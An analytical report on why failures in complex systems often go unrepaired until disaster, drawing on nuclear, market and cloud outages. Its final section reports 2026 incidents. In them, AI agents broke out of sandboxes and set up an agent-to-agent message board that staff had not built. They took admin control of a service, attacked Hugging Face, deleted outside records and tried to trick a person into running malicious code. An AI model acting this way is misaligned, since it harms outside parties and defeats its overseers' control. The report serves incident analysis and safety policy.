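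Even firms that all suffer from a fault may leave it in place. Suppose a fault costs four firms $25,000 a year each, and any one could repair it for $30,000. No firm would recover the cost of the repair within a year if it paid alone, although the repair would save the four firms $100,000 in that time. They could split the cost at $7,500 each, but only if they know they share the fault. Contracts could make this easier. Participants at a government workshop in May 2026 wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that they also stressed access to evidence and a clear division of responsibility between vendors.

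### What reporting rules can and cannot replace

A firm that loses customers learns that something is wrong and also has a reason to fix it. Reporting rules mainly supply the information. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. In January 2026, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz argued in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 assumed one system would cause each incident in a single event. This leaves out harm from systems that react to each other and harm that builds up over many events. The German petrol market is one of their examples.

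They also objected that the draft gave users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report. This seems to be their most useful point for cases like the lost claim, where the patient is the first to notice any harm. A regulator who received fifty complaints like hers could ask all three firms for their records and combine them.

They criticized a draft, and the final text could fix the problem. They expected the guidance to become binding in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its main rules for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, policing and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. If the postponement also covers the duty to report, which is a separate legal question, the duty will produce little evidence about composition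 failures before the end of 2027.

Mondaq reports that the Commission's separate draft guidance on which systems count as high-risk would treat linked agents as one system if their joint actions serve a high-risk purpose. Applying the same principle to incident reports would answer part of the January criticism. It probably wouldn't cover the petrol stations, because selling petrol is not on the list of high-risk uses and the two stations have no joint purpose. Other parts of the Act may also matter. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, say that OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that bore the damage, but that future incidents may fall outside the rules.

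The United States has taken a voluntary approach. On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, and a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, aim the guidance particularly at agents that developers have not yet deployed, although deployers may use it too.

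Several of the practices address harm to outsiders. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies ask organisations to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, share timelines and transcripts with them, and report near misses to the government. Before restarting its agents, an organisation should check that its new controls would have caught the incident, perhaps by replaying it. This test is useful, but it is weak if the replay is exact, because a firm that had only blocked the fraudster's account number would pass.

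The definition leaves out many composition failures. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The false invoice would probably not qualify, because a fraudster supplied the details and the agents handled them as their owner intended. The petrol software did what the stations wanted, and every agent in the lost claim followed its rules. The agencies were writing about agents that exceed their limits, so even perfect compliance would reveal little about agents that do harm while staying within them.

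Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, proposes a short standard record that organisations and countries could exchange. It would cover the agent's assignment, what the agent did beyond it, the evidence, how the problem was detected and contained, and any effect on third parties. For failures that cross company boundaries, a shared reference number for each transaction would also help, because an investigator could match one firm's log with another's. The article acknowledges that careful reporting is expensive and that smaller developers may struggle to afford it.

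Making price data available can also have unintended effects. Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. Officials introduced the rule partly because they feared tacit collusion, and the data later allowed economists to detect the rise in margins. But Clark and Ershov point out that pricing software can use such data to train on rivals' prices and monitor them perfectly. The analysis also took time. Most adopters changed their pricing in mid-2017, margins began to rise about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software, and the economists' working paper is from January 2021. If no one is assigned to analyse the reports, a warning could take even longer.

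### Making the firm pay

Legal liability is meant to supply the missing motive. If injured people can identify the firm and win full damages with probability $p$, the firm expects to pay $pL$ even when it suffers no loss of its own. It then has a reason to make the repair whenever $pL$ exceeds $K$. A regulator does not need to know what the repair is, because the firm can look for the cheapest one.

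National Law Review expects the October practices to become a benchmark for courts deciding whether a firm was careless, although the practices are voluntary and the agencies say they are not legal guidance. A firm that had ignored them might then find it harder to defend itself, which would give its competitors a reason to adopt the practices before anything went wrong.

Liability works best when the harm is large and its source is clear. A driver who overpaid by €104 will not hire a lawyer. Many people can sue together, and Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage in 2022 and 2023. But those plaintiffs allege that landlords coordinated through a shared vendor. If each firm only adopted software that is legal to use, plaintiffs may have no case. In the lost claim, the hospital, insurer and collection company could each blame the other two. A court could hold every firm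 liable for the whole loss. That would encourage the firms to find the cause, but it might also discourage useful connections between their systems.

Liability can also discourage reporting. National Law Review advises firms to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that legal protections still apply to the results. This is sensible for one firm, but it may keep other firms from learning about a fault they share. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by barring near-miss reports from court while leaving firms liable for actual harm.

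Liability is weakest against the largest losses, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. If its assets are $A$, the most it can expect to pay is

$$p \times \min(L, A).$$

Suppose a vendor worth $50 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and would certainly be found liable. The expected loss to society is $10 million a year, but the vendor's expected payment is $50,000. The vendor would turn down a $100,000 repair whose value to society was a hundred times its cost. Larger damages would not help, since bankruptcy already caps what the vendor can lose.

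Compulsory insurance can help with this. If the vendor had to carry $1 billion of cover, the expected payout would be about $1 million a year, and an insurer would want to inspect the system before accepting the risk. The insurer could charge less if the vendor added a daily limit on payments, which would give the vendor a financial reason to act before the first large failure, when engineers have no such failure to learn from. Cover of $1 billion would still leave most of a $10 billion loss unpaid.

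Insurers also need to be able to estimate the risk, and they need most failures to happen separately. Suppose an insurer collects $1,200 a year from each of 10,000 firms, or $12 million in total. If each firm has a 1% chance each year of a $100,000 claim and the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $10 million. But if the firms use the same payment agent and one fault hits all of them, it owes $1 billion. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley have sought to exclude AI liabilities that arise from systemic risks. Such exclusions are understandable, but they leave common-cause failures uninsured, and insurance might have done the most there to make up for the lack of warning from a smaller failure.

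### Comparing repair times

Researchers could find out how much these incentives matter by comparing how quickly firms repair failures that cost them money with how quickly they repair failures that cost outsiders money. Incident records would have to show how long each failure went unnoticed, when the firm told the people harmed, how long a lasting repair took, and who bore the loss. The failures should be similar in severity and difficulty of repair, since a difficult repair may take longer regardless of who bears the loss.

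The delays made public so far do not answer the question. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of a security company, estimates that about half of the recent incidents at AI labs reached an outside party. It reports that a false tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm one. These figures measure detection, notification and confirmation, which may be slow even at a firm that makes repairs quickly. There are also no comparable figures for failures that harmed only the labs.

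The comparison would have to include faults that nobody has repaired. Suppose firms repair all 100 of the faults that cost them money, but only 50 of the 100 that cost outsiders money, and repairs in both groups typically take 20 days. A comparison of completed repairs would show no difference in repair time between the two groups, even though half of the faults that cost outsiders money were never repaired.

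If firms repaired both kinds equally fast without any legal duty, concern for their reputation or for other people would probably be enough to prompt repairs, and the commercial argument would cover more failures than the inequality suggests. If outsiders waited much longer for repairs, researchers could check whether the gap narrowed after a court or legislature made firms liable. Profitable failures need a different test, because a firm that does not regard higher margins as a fault will never record a repair. An authority could ban pricing software in some regions from immediately matching rivals' price cuts, then check whether margins there fell.

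## Whether large failures in other complex systems had smaller forerunners

Nobody has yet kept the records that would show whether severe AI failures have minor forerunners. Nuclear plants, stock markets and cloud computing services are older, and people have studied their worst failures in detail. Some of those failures had clearer forerunners than others. Several engineers described one reactor fault in writing a year before it wrecked a plant. A market crash in 2010 had only doubtful forerunners, and the fault that began a computing outage in 2025 has no publicly known earlier case.

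### The valve at Davis-Besse

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but stuck open when the pressure fell. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the valve had closed, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours.

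Emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. But the operators were watching the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure, and they had been trained not to let it fill up. Its level was rising even though the reactor was losing water, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core went without water for long periods and was severely damaged. Investigators concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had left the pumps alone.

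Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the pumps. The plant was running at only 9% of full power, and a second valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious harm.

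Several people recognised the danger before the Pennsylvania accident. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote 13 months before it that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core, and that operators needed clearer instructions. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, analysed the misleading combination of rising level and falling pressure and sent his work to the manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In January 1978, a Commission official warned that operators were likely to make this mistake. Yet neither the manufacturer nor the Commission told the plants how operators should respond.

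This happened for several reasons. At Babcock & Wilcox, the people who understood the reactors best had little contact with those who trained operators. Relief valves had stuck open at its plants nine times, but the company neither told its customers nor stressed the problem in its training. The Commission had no good system for analysing the reports it received. It could also label a fault "generic", meaning that several plants shared it. An individual plant could then get its licence without solving the problem, and officials could put off a decision.

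The Commission's licensing rules made it easier to overlook such combinations. Applicants had to analyse accidents that began with a single failure, but not accidents in which two systems failed independently. Operator training had the same gap. This resembles testing the research agent and the payment agent separately but never together.

The owners of the plants had strong reason to prevent such an accident, which cost at least $1 billion. They could have fixed the fault with a page of instructions, but the people who had the engineers' warnings didn't pass them on to the owners. The fourth condition for a warning shot is that a party able to fix the fault has reason to. But that party must also hear about the fault.

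Three Mile Island also gave the nuclear industry a warning of worse accidents. Little radiation escaped. People within five miles received, on average, about a tenth of the dose they would get from natural background radiation in a year, and investigators expected no detectable increase in cancer. This time the industry responded. Later in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which circulates lessons from one plant to the others, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up an office to analyse operating reports. The investigators warned that technical repairs would achieve little if the same organisations made them with the same attitudes. They also wanted a single administrator to replace the five commissioners, but that did not happen.

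### Automatic sellers and automatic buyers

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises it, a trader triggered the crash by deciding to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at the futures regulator, valued the contracts at over $4 billion in *Crash Cart*. He said there was no single culprit, because bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous and buyers were already scarce.

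The trader used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This is reasonable when high volume means that many people want to buy. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within seconds. These firms bought some of the contracts and, to limit their own risk, quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded about 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The selling program could not distinguish this trading from real demand.

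A simplified model shows why that matters. Let $V_t$ be the number of contracts traded in minute $t$, and let $B$ be the trading that would have happened anyway. If each contract the program sells leads to $k$ trades as other firms pass it around, then

$$V_t = B + 0.09\,k\,V_{t-1}.$$

With $k = 5$, volume settles at about 1.8 times its normal level. With $k$ above about 11, each minute's volume exceeds the last, so the program keeps selling faster until it has nothing left to sell or nobody is buying. The value of $k$ that afternoon is unknown, and treating $k$ as constant is a simplification. But a test of the selling program in a market of ordinary investors, where $k$ is small, would not have revealed this runaway selling.

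According to Chilton, traders who profit from price differences between markets moved to other venues, and disruption was widespread across markets within minutes. Some shares briefly sold for a penny. Futures stopped falling when the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, which was long enough for buyers to return. This supports the advice from Leveson and colleagues to loosen the coupling between parts.

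It is harder to say whether a smaller event had shown this danger. Within the previous year, the market had absorbed a similarly large sale by the same firm, but the firm had spread that sale over more than five hours, trading partly by hand and partly with programs that considered price and time. In 2010 it sold as many contracts in about 20 minutes, so the earlier sale was weak evidence of how the new method would perform.

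The crash of October 1987 is a better candidate for a forerunner of the 2010 Flash Crash. Programs that automatically sold futures as prices fell helped to drive prices down further. The 1987 crash was larger than the Flash Crash, and it led exchanges to agree to halt the whole market after a steep fall. By 2010 the rule required a fall of 10%, and the market fell about 9%, so the rule did not trigger a halt. The rule also did not protect individual shares, some of which lost almost all their value.

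Neil Johnson and colleagues later searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for much briefer disturbances and counted more than 18,000 sudden crashes and spikes, each lasting less than a second and a half. Some of these happened before May 2010, and most people would never have noticed them. But other researchers blame many such events on single large orders that swept across several exchanges. If they are right, those events had a different cause from the Flash Crash and were not forerunners of it.

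The cause of the 2010 flash crash was hard to trace, even though the crash was very public. Regulators took almost five months to publish their findings. In 2015 American authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he never meant to fill, and said that this had contributed to the crash. Regulators would probably not have spent months investigating if they had seen only a one-second spike in 2008.

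### The trading halts of August 2015

After the Flash Crash, regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. By 2013, trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price stayed outside a set range. A severe test came on 24 August 2015, when the market opened sharply lower. Exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times, in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which are bundles of shares that investors can buy and sell as one.

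These pauses had some success, and shares did not trade for pennies as they had in 2010. But affected securities averaged nearly three pauses each, which suggests that one pause often failed to restore order. Some funds briefly lost more than a fifth of their value, although the shares they held had fallen much less.

The pauses were partly responsible. Trading firms usually keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper. If trading in some of those shares has stopped, a firm can't be sure what the fund is worth and may leave the market until it can. Pausing a share protected that share but made the funds that held it harder to price. The repair to one composition failure had therefore contributed to another, and exchanges later had to change how they reopen paused securities.

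### One delayed program and a missing address

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. On 19 October 2025, its database service DynamoDB became unreachable in northern Virginia, and many services that depended on it also failed. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the outage also severely disrupted the messaging app Signal for hours.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) traces the outage to the software that maintains DynamoDB's network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put the plans into effect, so that the service survives if one copy fails. That night, two of them got in each other's way:

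1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and began to apply it. Unusual delays then held it up.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans. The second Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan there with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and the result was now out of date.
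4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, found a plan many generations old, and deleted it. That was the plan now in use, so DynamoDB's main address no longer pointed to any machine.

Deleting the active plan also stopped every Enactor from applying later plans, so people had to repair the record by hand. The Enactor's age check worked but ran too early, and the clean-up correctly deleted an old plan. Running three copies protected the service against the loss of one, but it also made this failure possible.

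AWS calls the fault latent and mentions no earlier occurrence, but its description suggests that harmless ones were possible. If the first Enactor had been only slightly late, it would have replaced the newest plan with a slightly older one. The clean-up would not have deleted that plan, because it deleted only much older ones, and the next update would have corrected the mistake without customers noticing. If this ever happened, an alarm for older plans replacing newer ones might have revealed the fault.

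Outsiders would probably not have heard about any smaller forerunners, because AWS promises public summaries only for events with broad and significant effects on customers. There may have been forerunners that only AWS knows about, or there may have been none.

Once the damage was visible, AWS quickly switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could repair the fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It bore at least some of the cost of the outage, and it controlled every copy of the software. Drexler's argument for pooled experience works best under these conditions, but here the first failure had already affected a large part of the internet.

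### Failures that outlast their trigger

Engineers had restored DynamoDB's addresses by 2:25 a.m., less than three hours after the outage began. But the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., so about 12 of its 14.5 hours came after they had repaired the original fault.

Much of the delay came from the service that rents out virtual computers. Its management software uses DynamoDB to renew a lease with every physical server every few minutes. Many leases expired during the outage, and when DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew them all. Each renewal took so long that it timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines to clear their queues.

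Nathan Bronson and colleagues introduced the term *metastable failure* in 2021 to describe a system staying down after the trigger has gone, because feedback keeps it overloaded. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and customers normally send 700. If a request times out, the customer's software retries it once. A brief fault makes every request time out, so the load doubles to 1,400. The service falls further behind, answers arrive too late to be useful, and the retries continue even though the original fault has gone.

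More generally, if the service can handle $C$ requests a second and software repeats each failed request $r$ times, the service recovers by itself only if normal load is below

$$\frac{C}{1+r}.$$

Here, that is 500 requests a second. Between 500 and 1,000, the service works normally until something disturbs it, then stays down until somebody reduces the load. An engineer who watches only the error rate can't tell the safe range from the dangerous one.

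This also explains how a forerunner can be falsely reassuring. If the same brief fault had struck at night, with 400 requests a second, the load would have risen only to 800 and the service would have recovered. An engineer might then conclude that the service handles such faults well. The Davis-Besse event was misleading in a similar way because the reactor was running at only 9% power. Learning from it required asking what the same event would have done at full power, as the Babcock & Wilcox engineer did.

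AWS had already suffered a failure much like the lease problem. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, a brief network fault in September 2015 led many storage servers to request their data assignments from a central service at the same time. The responses took too long, so the servers stopped accepting customers' requests and retried. The retries kept the central service so busy that engineers couldn't add capacity to it until they paused the servers' requests. They restored DynamoDB almost five hours after the network fault.

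The 2015 failure also had a gradual warning. For months, customers had been adopting a new feature that made the answers longer, which brought the time needed to send them close to the limit. AWS acknowledged that it had not monitored the length of the answers closely enough. An alarm on their length could have prompted engineers to act before anything failed.

The company then added capacity to that central service, monitored it more closely, and made servers send it requests less often and wait longer for a reply. It also changed several other services that had struggled to recover. Ten years later, a different service failed when too many servers tried to renew their status at once. This shows that a firm can thoroughly repair one system and still be vulnerable to the same pattern of failure in another. AWS may have written the later software after 2015, so the second failure isn't evidence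 that anyone ignored the lesson of the first.

Lexiang Huang and colleagues (2022) examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations and found that retries helped sustain more than half of them. They judged that at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over the previous decade were metastable. Because the pattern recurs, engineers can look for it before a system fails. They can find software that responds to failure by creating more work, interrupt it briefly under full load, and see whether it recovers. Teams of AI agents that restart failed tasks would be obvious candidates for this test.

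### Do minor accidents share causes with fatal ones?

Factory safety managers have argued for decades about whether small accidents warn of large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce deaths in proportion.

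The numbers are weak evidence because Heinrich's original records are lost and nobody can check them. A more serious objection is that a ratio doesn't show whether minor and serious accidents have the same causes. A factory could have 300 paper cuts for every death in a chemical explosion, and preventing the paper cuts would save no lives. In the United States, recorded workplace injuries have fallen faster than workplace deaths, which is hard to explain if they always have the same causes.

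An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. Managers there had taken comfort from improving injury rates, which mostly measured falls, cuts and similar accidents. But flammable vapour had escaped from the same unit's vent stack eight times since 1994. Those releases were much better forerunners of the explosion than the injuries were, but they did little harm, so a manager who ranked events by the number of people hurt would have overlooked them.

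Other evidence supports a narrower version of the triangle. Linda Bellamy analysed about 23,000 workplace accidents in the Netherlands and found that minor accidents can reveal the causes of severe ones if both involve the same hazard. For example, the same loose ladder could cause one worker to break a wrist and another to die. In a study of seven large companies, about a fifth of recorded injuries could plausibly have been fatal or life-changing. If that share is typical, a company could prevent the other 80% of injuries without reducing the risk of death.

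This is a reason for firms that use AI agents to record failures by the route they took rather than by their cost. Few accountants would investigate a false invoice for $12, but it would reveal the same open route to the payment agent as one for $8,400.

### No forerunner, or one that nobody used

Whether a disaster had a forerunner depends partly on how broadly one describes its cause, since nearly every failure is new in its exact details but almost none is new in its general type. The exact sequence of events in the 2025 AWS failure may never have happened before, but programmers have known for decades that it is dangerous to check a condition and act on the result later, when the condition may have changed.

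A useful test is whether the obvious repair after the earlier failure would have prevented the later one. Davis-Besse passes because an instruction to leave the pumps running would have protected both plants. The 2015 outage passes only if AWS also looked for the same pattern beyond the affected service. The table applies the five conditions for a warning shot with this test in mind.

| Failure | Best earlier evidence | Condition that failed | What might have helped |
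|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Davis-Besse, 1977 | The fourth in practice, since the owners never got the finding, and so the fifth | A duty to warn every plant and check that it acted |
| Flash Crash | The 1987 crash, and perhaps very short price spikes | Perhaps the second and third for the spikes; the fifth for 1987 | Tests with many trading programs together, and faster halts |
| AWS address fault, 2025 | None publicly known | The first, or the second if harmless cases went unseen | Deliberate delays in testing, and an alarm for overwritten plans |
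| AWS lease failure, 2025 | The DynamoDB outage of 2015 | The fifth, since the repair did not reach this service | A search for the same pattern in every service |

If a forerunner existed and nobody used it, the remedy is mostly organisational. Someone needs to be responsible for reading reports from many users, deciding which incidents might have been severe, and making sure that others act. More testing would have helped little at Babcock & Wilcox, because an engineer there already had the answer. A reporting rule alone would also have helped little, because the regulator had already received the Tennessee Valley Authority's analysis.

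If no forerunner existed, better reporting can't help, and engineers have to create the small failure themselves. For the address fault, they could have slowed one Enactor in a test system until its plan was hours old. They can also limit the damage from faults they haven't thought of. During the 2025 outage, load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, removed healthy machines that failed health checks because their network settings had not yet arrived. AWS later decided to cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

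A firm that sees only the disaster may choose the wrong remedy. It may assume that it ignored a warning and collect thousands of reports that contain nothing relevant, or assume that nobody could have known and pay for elaborate tests when an engineer's memo already contains the answer.

### How hindsight and the choice of cases mislead

A forerunner is much easier to find after the disaster than before it, as Perrow said of the signals at Three Mile Island. Williams and Yampolskiy note that Perrow's school made a similar complaint about theories of gradual drift away from the rules. Such theories explain past disasters well but may not help anyone spot the next one.

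American nuclear plants were sending their regulator about 2,000 reports a year. Suppose that one report each year described a true forerunner, and that an analyst could recognise such a report 90% of the time but also raised a false alarm over 5% of the others. The analyst would flag about 100 reports, each with less than a 1% chance of being the important one, so the warning would have been less obvious than it seems in hindsight. If investigating each flagged report cost $50,000, the total would be about $5 million a year, compared with at least $1 billion for the accident, so acting on warnings would not necessarily have been too expensive.

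Davis-Besse is more convincing than most forerunners because people wrote down what it meant before the disaster. Researchers comparing cases could give more weight to dated predictions than to resemblances noticed later. By that standard, the very short price spikes are weak evidence, because researchers linked them to the Flash Crash afterwards.

The choice of cases can bias the result in either direction. Suppose there are 120 serious faults, of which 100 produce a forerunner and 20 don't. If engineers repair 90 of the 100 in time, the other 10 cause disasters, and so do the 20 without a forerunner. A history of disasters would rarely mention the 90 repairs. In this example, two-thirds of the disasters had no forerunner, even though five-sixths of the faults had one. As engineers get better at acting on warnings, the share of disasters without a forerunner rises.

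Long inquiries have the opposite effect, because they tend to find forerunners that shorter ones would miss. The investigation of Three Mile Island could draw on internal memos from the manufacturer and the regulator, while AWS investigated itself and published a short summary within days. Three Mile Island has a well-known forerunner and the AWS failure has no known one, but this contrast might be smaller if the two inquiries had been equally thorough.

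All three failures were also survivable, so they aren't evidence of how often one-shot failures have forerunners. Researchers can't estimate any rate from three cases chosen because they are famous. To estimate one, they would have to draw severe failures at random from a complete list, search equally hard for forerunners of each, and do the same for similar systems that did not fail.

### Where AI agents may differ

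Relief valves and their operating instructions changed slowly, so what happened in 1977 was still relevant in 1979. Developers of AI agents replace the underlying models much more often, so engineers would need to keep each failed task and rerun it on every new version. Otherwise, they may assume that the new model fixed the fault.

AI developers are in some respects better placed than the nuclear industry was. They can often rerun a dangerous task safely, which nobody could do with a working reactor, and they can correct every customer's copy quickly. But Babcock & Wilcox could have sent a letter to every plant, so it did not fail to warn them for lack of a quick way to reach customers.

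An agent may also find an unexpected way to complete its task, as the agent incidents of 2026 showed. If a repair closes one route, the agent may find another, which a stuck valve cannot do. The repair may therefore do less against an agent than against a mechanical fault, even if it removes the immediate cause. Experience with valves and address records can't show how large that difference is.

Learning systems can have another kind of quiet period. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a problem called bursting in controllers that adjust themselves to the equipment they run. While conditions are steady, the controller's input varies too little to keep its settings accurate, so they slowly drift. The controller then suddenly starts to oscillate, which gives it enough information to correct itself, and it looks normal again. Agents that revise their own memory or instructions might drift in a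 similar way, though this is only an analogy. If they did, a long period without failures could contribute to the next one.

Agents could also become part of the feedback that keeps a system down. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, expects some teams to let AI agents respond first when a computer system fails. Hochstein thinks the agents will often succeed, but foresees an incident in which an agent's repair makes matters worse. In this scenario, the agent keeps trying, and people join in only after several failed attempts. They must then work out both the original fault and what the agent has done since. This is a forecast, and Hochstein does not estimate how likely such an incident is.

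The AWS outages suggest that if an agent controls the repairs, people need a way to stop it that still works when the rest of the system doesn't. In 2025 engineers restored the load balancers by switching off the automation that was removing healthy machines, and in 2015 they had to pause the servers' requests before they could change anything else. An outage can also block access to controls, as it did in 2025 when some AWS customers couldn't sign in to the console they use to manage their systems.

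## What the agent incidents of 2026 warned of, and what developers did

In 2026, agents that AI laboratories were training or testing broke into outside computer systems. These incidents are a first chance to check the five conditions for a warning shot against recent AI systems. In the worst incident, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Smaller incidents of the same kind had happened at OpenAI in the previous two months, and some of its staff had noticed them. OpenAI did not remove the cause in time, but it caught a similar incident in September much faster.

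### From the incident to the announcement

The table covers six incidents or groups of incidents. The delay runs from the start of the incident to the first public account, except in the Medicare case, where it runs to OpenAI's notice to Australia.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned | When it came out | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models entered three organisations during misconfigured evaluations | From April | Unclear, but by 30 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some training |
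| A Google Gemini model caused a breach in a contractor's test | May | Unclear | About September | Roughly 4 months | Unclear |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | About 10 September | 84 days | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days | OpenAI withdrew the main model, cut network access and extended monitoring |
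| Anthropic and OpenAI agents took unauthorised actions in UK government tests | 25 to 28 July | Unclear | By 5 August | At most 11 days | Unclear |
| An OpenAI model reached the internet during training | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September | At most 5 days | OpenAI paused training for 11 days and moved it offline |

The delays for the Gemini and Medicare cases come from the TechRadar article on the victims of agent incidents.

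The Anthropic cases began as exercises. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* explains that the models were told their targets were simulated, but configuration errors had left a route to the internet open. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. An internal research model compromised unrelated accounts before stopping. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after it tried and failed to abort.

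The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran the British tests. In 122 runs it recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that these actions included an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code.

Slow detection caused almost all of the delay in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents, and one more day to announce this. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by nine days, whereas a law requiring immediate disclosure would have shortened it by one. The Medicare and Gemini delays may have a different explanation, but outsiders can't tell whether detection or disclosure was slow without knowing when the developers found out.

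The delays seem to get shorter during the year partly because, by early autumn, only the recent incidents that were disclosed quickly had become public. An incident on 20 September that took 84 days to come out, as the Medicare one did, would not become public until 13 December.

A larger collection has the same bias. Manifold Security, a company that secures AI systems, listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Public reports gave a full account of the root cause for only 24% of the incidents and the exact model and version for only 12%, so other firms would struggle to learn from most of them.

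Counts of incidents vary too much to show a trend. Hindustan Times reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. That is about 340 in one month, nearly six times Manifold's total for 15 months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. These numbers measure different things, and a rise in any of them could come from closer attention.

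### What OpenAI had seen by early July

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and much of the report covers earlier events. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what an agent can reach. The sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not open. The agent worked on it for a long time, then tried and failed to reach the outside through the package service. Four days later, another agent left a note on that service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had set up. By 26 May, agents were using information from the board to reach the internet.

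Staff noticed some of this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents getting internet access that OpenAI did not allow. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. A week later, the agents' heavy activity crashed the service. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator control over it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, repaired the flaw that had given agents control, and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board.

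| Earlier sign | Days before the attack of 11 July |
|---|---|
| First message from one agent to others | 60 |
| An internal team sees the board and forbidden internet access | 46 |
| Alert, after which the evaluation continues | 14 |
| Evaluations restart after the first repair | 4 |

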